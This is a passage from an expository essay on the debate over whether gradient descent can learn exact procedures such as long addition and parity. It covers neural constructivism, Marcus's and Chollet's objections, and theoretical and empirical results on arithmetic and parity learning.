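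Rule and Piantadosi describe related models, including a 2012 one by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, that place this kind of learning in a formal language with a small set of primitives. Suppose a learner can check whether a set has exactly one member, take a member away, and find the next word in the counting list. It can combine these primitives into a rule: if the set has one member, say "one"; otherwise take one away, find the word for what is left, and say the next word. Given seven marbles, the rule produces "seven", although none of the primitives is about seven.

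The philosopher Georges Rey objects that a child who can put this rule together could already express the number concepts, so bootstrapping only brings them into use. Carey replies that if having a concept only means being able to acquire it, then even the most extreme opponent of innate ideas would agree that all concepts are present at birth. They disagree mostly about what it means to "have" a concept. The child does gain the ability to count sets of any size, and the origin of the rule that provides this ability still needs to be explained.

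### A learner that grows

Other replies challenge the assumption that the learner's structure is fixed. Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author on the exclusive-or proof and a participant in the Royaumont debate, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* that AI could shorten the list of structures thought to be innate by showing how a learner might acquire them. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) suggested that a neural system could reach more powerful structures by organising itself, without combining existing concepts in the way Fodor described.

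In *The neural basis of cognitive development*, Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) developed this idea into a theory they called neural constructivism. They argue that the brain adds structure as it learns, in response to activity that comes partly from the environment. The learner therefore builds its hypothesis space during learning instead of searching one that was there from the start.

Quartz and Sejnowski begin with a statistical dilemma. A small network may be unable to come close to the right answer, an error called bias. A large network can represent so many functions that it needs a great many examples to rule out the wrong ones, and the resulting error is called variance. Nativists escape the dilemma by building in the right assumptions. Quartz and Sejnowski instead propose starting with a small network and adding units where the errors are, slowly enough that the growing body of examples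 keeps variance under control. They cite a 1990 proof by Halbert White that a network growing at a suitable rate can learn essentially any mapping from inputs to outputs as the number of examples grows without limit.

They also cite a counting argument against fixed spaces. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, which can be labelled yes or no in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways. A network with 20 weights of 32 bits each has at most 2⁶⁴⁰ settings, so it can represent at most one in 2³⁸⁴ of those labellings. But nearly all of the labellings have no pattern. A growing network could store one only by seeing nearly all the answers, since the answers it had seen would not help it predict the rest.

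They use synapse counts as biological evidence. A rival theory, selectionism, holds that the brain first overproduces connections and experience then removes the useless ones. A 1986 study of rhesus monkeys seemed to support it, finding that synapse density peaked at two to four months in every cortical region examined and then fell sharply. In a larger sample from the prefrontal cortex, published in 1994, density peaked at around two months but did not start to fall until puberty. Quartz and Sejnowski add that the brain also grows during this period, so a constant density means it is gaining synapses.

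They also argue that the early cortex is largely uniform, and that each region gets its function from the input it receives. Sirois, Spratling and colleagues (2008) defend a later version of the theory in *Précis of Neuroconstructivism*. They report that recent reviews favour a compromise in which gene activity makes some areas better suited to certain functions from early on, and experience shapes the details.

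### Training three units

Quartz and Sejnowski also cite a 1988 proof by Stephen Judd that finding suitable weights for a given network is an NP-complete problem, and an extension by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest to networks of just three units. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If none does, no training procedure can always quickly find weights that fit a given set of examples, even when such weights exist.

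The three units are two hidden units and an output, much like the exclusive-or network, except that each unit outputs only 0 or 1 and the number of inputs can grow. The theorem shows that a function can be in a network's hypothesis space and yet be impractical to find. It covers every training method, so it does not show a special weakness of gradient descent. It is also a worst-case result and leaves open whether the examples people care about are hard to fit. It does not cover approximate solutions or larger networks.

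Blum and Rivest noted that the difficulty depends on the fixed architecture, and that the problem becomes easy if the network can add hidden units. For yes-or-no inputs, the network can have one hidden unit for each "yes" example, which switches on only for that example, and an output that switches on whenever any hidden unit does. This fits every example quickly, but it answers "no" to every input it hasn't seen. Adding units therefore makes the data easy to fit but doesn't ensure that the network learns anything general.

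Quartz and Sejnowski's strongest claim comes from work by Eric Baum in 1988 and 1989. They take him to have shown that if any algorithm can learn something in a practical amount of time, a network able to add structure can too. This generality is plausible because any efficient program can be rewritten as a network of moderate size. But even if a suitable network exists, a given growth rule may not build it.

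### Cascade-correlation

Among the growing networks that Quartz and Sejnowski cite is cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced in 1990. It starts with no hidden units, only connections from the inputs to the outputs, and trains them until the error stops falling. It then trains several candidate units that receive the inputs but do not yet affect the output. For a network with one output, each candidate adjusts its incoming weights by gradient steps to increase the score

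S = | Σ (V − V̄)(E − Ē) |

where V is the candidate's output on an example, E is the network's remaining error on it, the bars mark averages, and the sum runs over the examples. A high score means that the candidate's output rises and falls with the error, so the network can use it to cancel some of that error. The algorithm installs the best candidate, freezes its incoming weights, retrains the output weights, and repeats. Each new unit also receives the outputs of the earlier hidden units, so the network gets deeper as it grows.

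Exclusive-or is a small test case. Without hidden units, the network can do no better than output ½ every time. The table compares a candidate that copies the first input with one that uses the relu function from earlier.

| x₁, x₂ | Error (output − target) | Copy of x₁ | relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +½ | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | −½ | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | +½ | 1 | 1 |
| Score S | | 0 | ½ |

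Copying an input is useless because the network already has that information. Once the relu unit is added, retraining the output weights can reach y = x₁ + x₂ − 2 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is exactly exclusive-or. The network needs one hidden unit instead of two because the inputs also connect directly to the output.

Unlike the gradient descent update rule, cascade-correlation lets the data help determine how many units the network has. It can turn a linear model that cannot express exclusive-or into a network that can. Gradient steps shape each new unit, but a rule that Fahlman and Lebiere wrote determines when to add one and what it connects to. By Perfors's reasoning, that rule defines its own latent space, which contains every network that cascade-correlation could build. Adding units therefore overcomes the limits of a particular architecture, but Fodor's conclusion still applies. Quartz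 and Sejnowski themselves accept that every learner needs some built-in assumptions.

### Marcus's objection

*Can connectionism save constructivism?* (Marcus, 1998) challenged the claim that neural networks support constructivism. Marcus criticised the models in *Rethinking Innateness* (Elman, Bates and colleagues, 1996), which argues that knowledge emerges from the interaction of biology and experience. He argued that these models depended on representations their designers had built in, and in his simulations they failed to derive abstract representations that the designers had not supplied. He also gave a formal account of why they do not generalise as people do.

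The update rule shows how this kind of failure can happen. Suppose a network with four inputs and four outputs learns to copy patterns of zeros and ones, and the fourth input is 0 in every training example. The weights leaving the fourth input then always have a gradient of zero, so they keep their random starting values. When the fourth input is 1, the network's response depends on those values and on training that has always pushed the fourth output towards 0. A person who understood the task as copying would copy the 1.

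Adding units does not solve this problem, because a new unit's weight from the fourth input would also have a gradient of zero. A network with weight-tying, which used one shared weight to connect each input to its matching output, could learn the copying rule from the first three positions and apply it to the fourth. But that works only because the designer assumed that all four positions follow the same rule. Elman and colleagues would not object to building in assumptions, since they write, "We are not empiricists." They disagree with Marcus about whether those assumptions have to include abstract representations, or whether a network can develop such representations from more general assumptions.

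## The claim that gradient descent learns only smooth functions

Marcus objected that the networks he tested did not find abstract rules by themselves. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet gives a more general reason to expect that failure. He describes a trained network as a static chain of continuous geometric transformations that map points in one space to points in another. That suits perception, where similar inputs should usually get similar answers, but Chollet argues that most programs cannot take this form because they follow exact, discrete steps. Gradient descent would then only fit a curve through the training examples, and the network would answer new questions by interpolating, or blending the answers to nearby examples.

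Chollet's main example is adding two numbers given as digits, such as 4357 + 8936. Long addition does this by adding the digits from right to left and carrying when a sum reaches 10. Chollet says that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of such sums becomes very accurate but keeps making mistakes, because it has not encoded this algorithm. He puts the accuracy of large language models at about 70%. He also says that a network can learn to sort five numbers, with occasional errors, but needs retraining on even more data to sort ten, while a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

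Chollet presents this as a problem with continuity, but much of its force comes from the fixed number of steps in an ordinary network.

### A switch made from a smooth curve

Gradient descent needs the loss to change gradually as the weights change, but this does not stop a network from making sharp distinctions between inputs. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Multiplying its input by a weight w makes the rise steeper:

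| Weight w | σ(wx) at x = −0.5 | σ(wx) at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.924 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.999955 |

With a weight of 20, the sigmoid is a switch for practical purposes. Its output is between 0.02 and 0.98 only for inputs within about 0.2 of zero, and a network that adds digits never has to handle such inputs. A column produces a carry if its total is 10 or more, and the total is always a whole number, so σ(20(s − 9.5)) gives 0.99995 for a total s of 10 and 0.00005 for a total of 9. Continuity restricts the function's values between whole numbers, but no total falls there. The exclusive-or network was also continuous, and it was exactly right on all four inputs.

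A steep switch keeps small errors from building up over a long sum. In 9999 + 1, the carry has to travel through every column. With a weight of 20, the first carry is 0.99995, so the next column totals 9.99995 instead of 10. That shortfall changes the next carry by only about 0.00000004, and the carry stays at 0.99995 however many nines follow. With a weight of 1, the carries are 0.62, 0.53 and 0.51, and they soon approach one half, where there is no way to tell whether to carry. In this circuit, any weight above 4 keeps the carry on the correct side of one half indefinitely.

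Gradient descent can find the steep weight. Suppose w starts at 1, and the targets are 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = −0.5. Treat the sigmoid's output as a probability, and let the loss be −log(probability of the correct answer). The gradient is −½(1 − σ(w/2)), which is never zero, so w keeps rising. With a learning rate of 1, w reaches 10 after about 600 steps and 20 after about 88,000, because the gradient shrinks as the answers improve.

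A trained network also usually ends in a discrete choice. A language model scores every possible next token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest score. The scores can be slightly wrong without changing the answer.

Chollet concedes that one could embed a discrete program in a continuous function, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points, but he thinks this is a poor way to get one. The resulting function can be compact. An AI research agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed a transformer with five parameters, including a sigmoid carry gate, that got 10,010 out of 10,010 ten-digit sums right. Because the agent designed this network instead of training it, the result shows that a transformer can express long addition, not that gradient descent would find it.

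### How many steps fit in one pass

The stronger part of Chollet's argument is that the network is "static". A network with 50 layers can perform at most 50 steps that each depend on the previous one, however long its input is, but long addition from right to left takes one step per digit.

Addition has a shortcut for finding carries. A column receives a carry if, skipping any columns that total 9, the next column to its right totals 10 or more. Transformers can in principle do this search in a few layers, because their attention mechanism lets each position use information from any other. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) accordingly places addition among the tasks that modern architectures can solve exactly.

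Some programs, even when shortened as far as possible, need more steps than a network can perform in one pass, so no setting of its weights can implement them. This supports Chollet's claim about expressibility for networks that answer in a single pass.

Designers can give a network more steps by applying the same layers repeatedly (recurrence) or by attaching an external memory. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) lists networks from 2014 onwards that use a tape, a stack or a table of memory slots. A language model can also write down intermediate results and read them back, which is known as chain of thought. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) notes that this allows step-by-step computation in principle, but the model has to keep the growing text available, so memory becomes the bottleneck.

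Chollet agrees that recurrence helps a little, because a recurrent network applies its transformation inside a loop. But he objects that programmers wrote the loop, and that the network passes information between steps as points in a continuous space. The carry circuit shows that continuous values can preserve a yes-or-no fact over any number of steps if each step pushes them back towards 0 or 1.

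### Longer inputs than in training

After training on three-digit sums, a network that blends stored examples has few useful ones for a 50-digit sum, but a network that has learned how to process one column can repeat that step. Researchers therefore train networks on short inputs and test them on longer ones, and they call success on the longer inputs length generalisation.

Ordinary networks usually do badly on this test. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that transformers for arithmetic typically handle inputs only two to seven times as long as those they were trained on, even with special formatting and worked steps. In one set of length tests reported in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, the best transformer scored 64.5% on binary addition.

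Recurrence improves generalization to longer inputs but doesn't solve the problem. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares a transformer with seven separate layers to one that reuses a single layer, applying it more times to longer inputs. On sequences of 11 to 19 swaps, longer than those in training, the recurrent model got 90.6% exactly right and the seven-layer model 28.1%. Between 20 and 40 swaps, the scores were 4.6% and zero, and beyond 40 the recurrent model had no advantage. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) finds that looped transformers break down at extreme lengths because their internal states degrade and the learned steps correct this very little, so errors accumulate. These transformers seem to lack the restoring effect of the steep carry switch.

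A good score on long inputs can also mislead. The Neural GPU, which Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced in 2015, learned binary addition and multiplication from 20-bit examples and made no errors on random 2,000-bit ones. A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever found that it failed on inputs with long carries, which are rare in random sums. In binary, a column passes on an incoming carry only when its two digits differ. This happens half the time, so the longest run of such columns in a random 2,000-bit sum is usually about ten.

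### How current models do on long arithmetic

Small language models that have to answer immediately still make errors like the ones Chollet describes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several of these models 16,991 multiplication problems with factors of up to four digits. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, as expected from a curve that passes near the right values. But when it got the tens digit wrong, that digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Blending nearby answers would not explain this. The pattern was weaker in other Qwen models and absent in models from Meta and Google.

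Bie and colleagues tested leading models from 2025 on sums of numbers with up to 100 digits and told them to write just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Many errors came from misaligning the two numbers. Another common error was a wrong carry in a column that totalled 9 or 10, the two totals closest to the threshold for carrying, where a switch that is not steep enough would also fail. These carry errors were roughly independent, so if each borderline carry fails with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2%, a sum with 15 borderline carries, typical of numbers with about 75 digits, would be right 74% of the time.

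When models can write out their work, the best ones now do much better than Chollet's 70%. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, made up of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with a budget of 32,768 tokens each. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked no different from its correct ones and used far less than the token budget. "Very high, but not 100%" still describes the best models' accuracy, though the errors now begin at lengths few people would attempt by hand.

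Weaker models still have difficulty following a given procedure. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 language models explicit lists of simple arithmetic steps, so the models did not need to discover any rule. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step lists to 20% on 95-step lists. Among models that showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

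### Exact procedures learned by gradient descent

These results don't settle whether gradient descent can learn an exact procedure, because the networks were ordinary and a test covers only some inputs. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, prove that it can learn one in an idealised setting. They break binary addition and multiplication into local rules, such as "if both bits are 1, write 0 and carry 1", and train a network with one hidden layer on the rules alone. The network then runs in a loop, and after each step a rounding rule turns every positive output into 1 and every other output into 0.

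The proof shows that each output is a weighted sum over the training rules. Rules that match the current input push the output towards the right answer, and rules that don't match push slightly against it. For addition, the output is correct as long as fewer than four non-matching rules interfere with it, and at most one ever does. The network can learn to add two 10-bit numbers from 40 training examples, although there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible pairs. The guarantee applies to the averaged output of many infinitely wide networks, and it holds only with high probability. Someone must also supply the rules separately, and the network needs retraining whenever the numbers become too large for its memory.

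Mohsenvand obtains a guarantee for a trained network by limiting what it can read at each step. Sketchpad trains a small addition to Qwen3.5-0.8B. At each step the network reads three cells of a sheet, such as two digits and a carry, and outputs a digit, a new carry and the next operation. Nothing else passes from one step to the next, and only 2,446 inputs can occur. Mohsenvand checked all of them on a laptop, which proves that the network's steps are correct for numbers of any length. The correct output scored at least 3.02 points above the next highest for every input, so the scores could shift by up to 1.5 without causing an error. The system solved all 220 problems, while Qwen3.5-0.8B alone solved at most 23. Mohsenvand also proves that no finite test can give such a guarantee if a step can read the earlier steps, as in chain of thought.

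This network in effect learned a complete table of 2,446 entries by gradient descent. Conventional code lays out the sheet and moves between cells, so Chollet could fairly say that programmers supplied most of the procedure.

That reply is less effective against Papazov and colleagues, whose networks had to discover part of the procedure. Their controller moves around an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, it reads the symbol x in its current cell and updates its hidden state h, a list of numbers that serves as its memory:

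new h = A[x] × h

Here A[x] is a table of weights specific to that symbol. Two similar tables score the possible symbols to write and the possible moves, and the controller takes the highest-scoring of each. The training data are traces of a hand-written program doing long addition or multiplication on the grid. They show what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal states, such as whether it is holding a carry. The controller therefore has to learn what to remember while it is trained by gradient descent to predict each action.

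| Task | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The best controllers made no errors at the longest lengths, even on repeated digits, which produce the long carries that made the Neural GPU fail. Adding two rows of 5,000 nines takes 50,070,010 actions, and all of them were correct.

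Papazov and colleagues then turned the trained controllers into discrete machines. One method runs a controller on random inputs, groups hidden states that lie close together, and treats each group as a single state. Another continues training with a penalty that pushes the controller's probabilities towards 0 or 1, then keeps only the most likely option. The team used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to generate eight proofs that the extracted machines follow the intended procedures on inputs of any length, and then checked the proofs. One of these machines is a universal interpreter of the kind Turing described. A controller with 4,335 parameters learned it from 75 traces of five programs and also ran five programs that were not in its training data.

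These results refute the claim that gradient descent cannot yield exact discrete procedures. The proofs cover the extracted machines. Extending them to the original networks requires assuming that the hidden states stay within the same groups, or close to their discrete counterparts, on every input. The team's tests support this assumption but do not prove it. Success also varied with the training schedule, and the version with probabilities could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

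### Learning from answers alone

People still designed the grid, the possible moves and the program that generated the traces. The traces also contain far more information than the pairs of sums and answers in Chollet's example. They show the correct grid at every step, so gradient descent doesn't have to work out from the answers alone what to write and where to move. Jonathon Cai, Richard Shin and Dawn Song proved in 2017 that a trained network had learned several sorting algorithms exactly, but its training traces were similarly detailed, marking where each subroutine began and ended.

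Learning from answers alone is harder for every learner, whether or not it uses gradients. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs. A learner may still be able to learn addition from such examples, but it also needs an inductive bias.

Even full traces may fit more than one procedure. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty controller for binary addition that reproduces every trace for numbers up to three digits long but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 states, while the correct program has 11. Their larger networks could have represented the faulty controller, yet five of the six training configurations passed the 5,000-digit tests. The team considers this evidence that gradient descent favours rules that continue to work, but leaves the source of that preference open.

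## What gradient descent provably can and cannot find

Papazov and colleagues' networks found exact rules for arithmetic, but their training data showed every step of the procedure. Theorists who study what gradient descent can learn from inputs and answers alone use parity as their standard test. Each string of bits is labelled +1 if a fixed, hidden subset of its positions holds an even number of ones, and −1 if it holds an odd number. Exclusive-or is the parity of two bits. The learner must identify the subset from labelled strings, and for 30-bit strings there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, about a billion.

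A network with one hidden layer of 3d/2 ReLU units can express a parity of d bits. In *Failures of Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with 10d hidden units, more than enough to express the solution, on randomly chosen parities. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

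### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

Let p(x) be the network's output on input x, h(x) the correct label, and the loss the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))². For any one weight, let g(x) be its sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. The gradient for that weight is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

Only the second term involves the target. The gradient can therefore reveal the hidden subset only through the correlation between the labels and g.

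Two bits have four subsets. The table gives the labels each subset produces, along with the sensitivity of a weight that affects the output only on the input (1, 1).

| x₁, x₂ | No bits | First bit | Second bit | Both bits | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Average of label × g | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ | |

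Any two label columns agree on exactly half the rows, so they are uncorrelated, and the same holds for the parities of longer strings. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular axes, and g behaves like an arrow whose components along those axes are its correlations with the functions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components cannot add up to more than the arrow's squared length, which is the average of g². Here the four squared correlations are 1/16 each and add up to ¼, exactly the average of g².

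With more candidate targets, the same total is divided among more of them. Adding up over all the weights gives Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' theorem:

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / number of candidate targets

G² is the average squared sensitivity, summed over all the weights. With 2ᵈ parities, the choice of target typically changes the gradient by at most about G/2^(d/2), which is G/32,768 for 30 bits and about a billionth of G for 60 bits. Single-precision numbers keep only about seven significant digits, so at 60 bits, if the rest of the gradient is comparable in size to G, rounding removes the target's effect. Every target then produces the same first step and, by the same argument, the same second step. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that training follows the same path whatever the target, unless it runs for an exponential number of steps.

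The proof assumes only that the output changes smoothly with the weights, so the bound holds for any architecture. Extra units or layers could offset the effect of a longer string only by raising G, which would have to double for every two bits added.

The examples do contain enough information to identify the subset. If a string has ones only in positions 1 and 2 and its label is odd, exactly one of those positions is in the subset. Each example supplies an equation of this kind, and slightly more than d of them usually determine the subset. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, then solves them quickly. The difficulty also depends on the subset being unknown in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits in a string.

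### Learning from one example at a time

The theorem concerns a gradient averaged over all possible inputs, and the averaging removes the signal. SGD can also take a step on a single example, whose label then affects the gradient at full strength. In *On the universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD used this way can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

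Every such algorithm keeps a memory and updates it based on its current contents and a new example. Abbe and Sandon build a network that does the same. Some of its weights serve as the memory, and the rest form a circuit that reads the memory and the new example and computes which memory weights to change. The circuit can control those changes because the gradient on a weight is proportional to the number arriving at its connection. If the circuit sends zero, SGD leaves the weight unchanged; otherwise, SGD changes it by a predictable amount. The design also keeps SGD from altering the circuit. A network that emulates Gaussian elimination in this way learns parities of any length.

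Small errors do not break the construction. It still works if every weight shifts at every step by up to 1/(n²t), where t is the number of examples. For 60 bits and 100 examples, that is about three millionths, or nearly 50 times the rounding error of single precision for a weight near 1. (The theorem is about growth rates, so these figures only indicate the scale.)

Abbe and Sandon show that the universal result fails when each step averages over all the data, or over a large enough batch of fresh examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how the batch size at which this happens depends on numerical precision. If gradients between −1 and 1 are rounded to multiples of ρ and each step averages over b examples, SGD can still imitate any learner when b is below 1/(8ρ). When b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can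 do no more than a statistical query learner, which is given only approximate averages and provably cannot learn parities efficiently. With ρ = 1/256, SGD can still imitate any learner for batches of fewer than 32 examples, and with ρ = 2⁻²⁴ that limit rises to about two million. Precision matters because one example changes an average of b numbers by about 1/b, and that change is lost unless the rounding is finer.

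The universal result depends heavily on the starting network, whose weights Abbe and Sandon design carefully, whereas ordinary training starts from random weights. Their network contains the learning algorithm before training begins, and SGD only writes to its memory. The same starting network works for every problem that some algorithm can learn within a given limit on examples and time, so it need not be designed for a particular task. Abbe and Sandon accept that there may be no practical reason to train networks this way, and they suggest studying typical architectures and starting weights next. Their theorem still rules out any general claim that gradient steps on a fixed architecture cannot acquire a learnable procedure.

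Yarotsky's *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow* studies gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where each target is a list of d numbers. For any probability distribution over the targets, Yarotsky constructs a two-parameter model that learns all but an arbitrarily small fraction of them. But whenever a model has fewer than d parameters, every target has unlearnable targets arbitrarily close to it. The two-parameter model also requires an infinite hierarchical construction that no single elementary formula can express, so here too the designer has supplied most of the structure before training begins.

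### What built-in wiring saves

Even when a network can represent a structure and gradient descent can find it, learning it may take far more data than training a network that has the structure built in. For example, a wide enough fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one, but Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that under standard training it can need far more examples to learn the same task.

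In one task, the input is 2d numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, and the label indicates whether the first or second half has the larger sum of squares. A two-layer convolutional network learns this to any given accuracy from a number of examples that does not grow with d, and training only its second layer by gradient descent is enough. A fully connected network trained by SGD from normally distributed starting weights needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d².

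The proof relies on a rotational symmetry. Each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and that sum stays the same if the inputs and weights are rotated in the same way. Random bell-curve weights have no preferred direction, so a rotated set is as likely a starting point as the original. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so rotating the data rotates the step in the same way. Rotating all the data beforehand therefore does not change the trained network's predictions, averaged over its random starts.

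Because of this symmetry, a network that can learn the original task must be able to learn every rotated version from the same number of examples. In a rotated version, the "first half" is a mixture of all 2d numbers. Specifying the relevant rotations takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, and each yes-or-no label gives at most one bit, so the learner needs on the order of d² labels. The convolutional network doesn't need that many because its wiring already distinguishes the original arrangement from the rotated ones.

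An even simpler example resembles Marcus's copying problem. The input has d slots, all zero except one, which holds +1 or −1, and the label is that number. After fewer than d/2 examples, at least half the slots have been zero in every example. An input whose nonzero entry is in one of those slots is perpendicular to all the training inputs, so by symmetry the network is equally likely to give either answer for it. Its overall error is therefore at least a quarter.

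Changing the training algorithm reduces the gap. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. A fully connected network trained with Adam still has a weaker symmetry, because it treats its inputs as an unordered collection and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Li and colleagues test this with a row of d pixels, two of them lit. The learner must tell whether the lit pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any learner with the weaker symmetry needs at least d/10 examples, or 100 for a row of 1,000 pixels, to bring its average error down to a quarter. A convolutional network that fits its training data needs only nine examples to have a 99% probability of making no errors.

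The theorem covers standard starting weights. It does not cover Bencomo and colleagues' learned starting weights, which greatly helped fully connected networks, because these need not be symmetric. Data can also supply structure that the wiring lacks, and convolution-like wiring sometimes emerges in training.

### Progress that the error does not show

The parity bound depends on the number of candidate targets, so limiting the candidates should make learning possible. If the hidden subset contains exactly 3 of 50 bits, there are 19,600 candidates and the signal is about G/140. If the subset can be any size, the signal is about G/33,000,000.

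Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on these sparse parities, using strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits and subsets of 2, 3 or 4. For every main combination of architecture, batch size and type of starting weights, SGD reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs at one or more of the learning rates tried. For a subset of k bits in a string of n, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the minimum for any learner that relies on averages, even though nothing in the networks favoured small subsets. The growth became steeper for longer strings, however.

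Barak and colleagues found that SGD was not guessing at random, even though the usual training curve stayed at chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. None of a million runs finished unusually early, as some would have with random guessing. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples also took similar amounts of time.

The first gradient step increases the weights on the relevant bits relative to the others. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the relevant bits. For example, suppose a relu unit has five inputs and all its weights equal 1, the label is y = x₁x₂, and the loss is −y times the unit's output. The gradient on weight i is then minus the average of y × xᵢ over all inputs, counting zero where the unit is off. For the relevant bit x₁, the product y × x₁ is x₂, because x₁² = 1. Since x₂ is strongly correlated with whether the unit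 is on, the gradient is −3/16. For the irrelevant bit x₃, the product is x₁x₂x₃, which has a weak negative correlation with whether the unit is on, so the gradient is +1/16. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises both relevant weights to 1.19 and lowers the other three to 0.94.

One unit of this kind cannot compute the parity, but its gradient already separates the relevant bits from the rest. In general, the gradient involves a product of k − 1 bits for a relevant position and k + 1 for an irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two gradients a Fourier gap. It shrinks as strings get longer, and detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. Their full proof for a two-layer network covers only particular starting weights and large batches, although training also succeeded in experiments with one example per step.

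A second idealised network shows why the error stays flat. It splits the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum in each block, and multiplies the sums together. If all weights start at 1, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, and each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three blocks, the rate is w², so w = 1/(1 − t) at time t, which grows without limit as t approaches 1. The table shows the resulting accuracy for blocks of 101 bits.

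| Time t | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

The 100 irrelevant bits in each block typically add up to about 10 in either direction, which hides the relevant bit until its weight is of similar size. By the halfway point the weight has doubled, but accuracy has hardly changed. Barak and colleagues prove that, as blocks get longer, the network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%. A flat error curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning nothing.

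Networks trained on a small fixed set of examples, with a penalty on large weights, showed a related delay. They fitted the training examples perfectly long before they answered new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking.

### Intermediate answers

Labeling the intermediate steps as well as the final result can also strengthen the signal. Suppose the training data for a 30-bit parity also gave the running parity after each position. At each position the learner would then choose between only two rules, "ignore this bit" and "flip the answer if this bit is 1". The signal could therefore be as large as G/√2, compared with G/32,768 when the data include only the final answer.

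Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a version of this with pictures. Each example consisted of k small images of a line, each labeled +1 or −1 depending on the line's slope. The overall label was the product of these k labels, so the network had to learn both how to judge a slope and how to compute a parity. They trained one copy of the network on the overall label alone, and another on the labels of the individual images as well. The first copy learned much more slowly and sometimes made no progress, even though it was trained for 20,000 steps and the second for only 2,500. The gap widened as k increased. They attribute the gap to the gradient estimates, which had much more noise relative to signal without the extra labels.

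This accounts for part of the success of the arithmetic networks that learned from traces, which replaced one hard search with many easy ones.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

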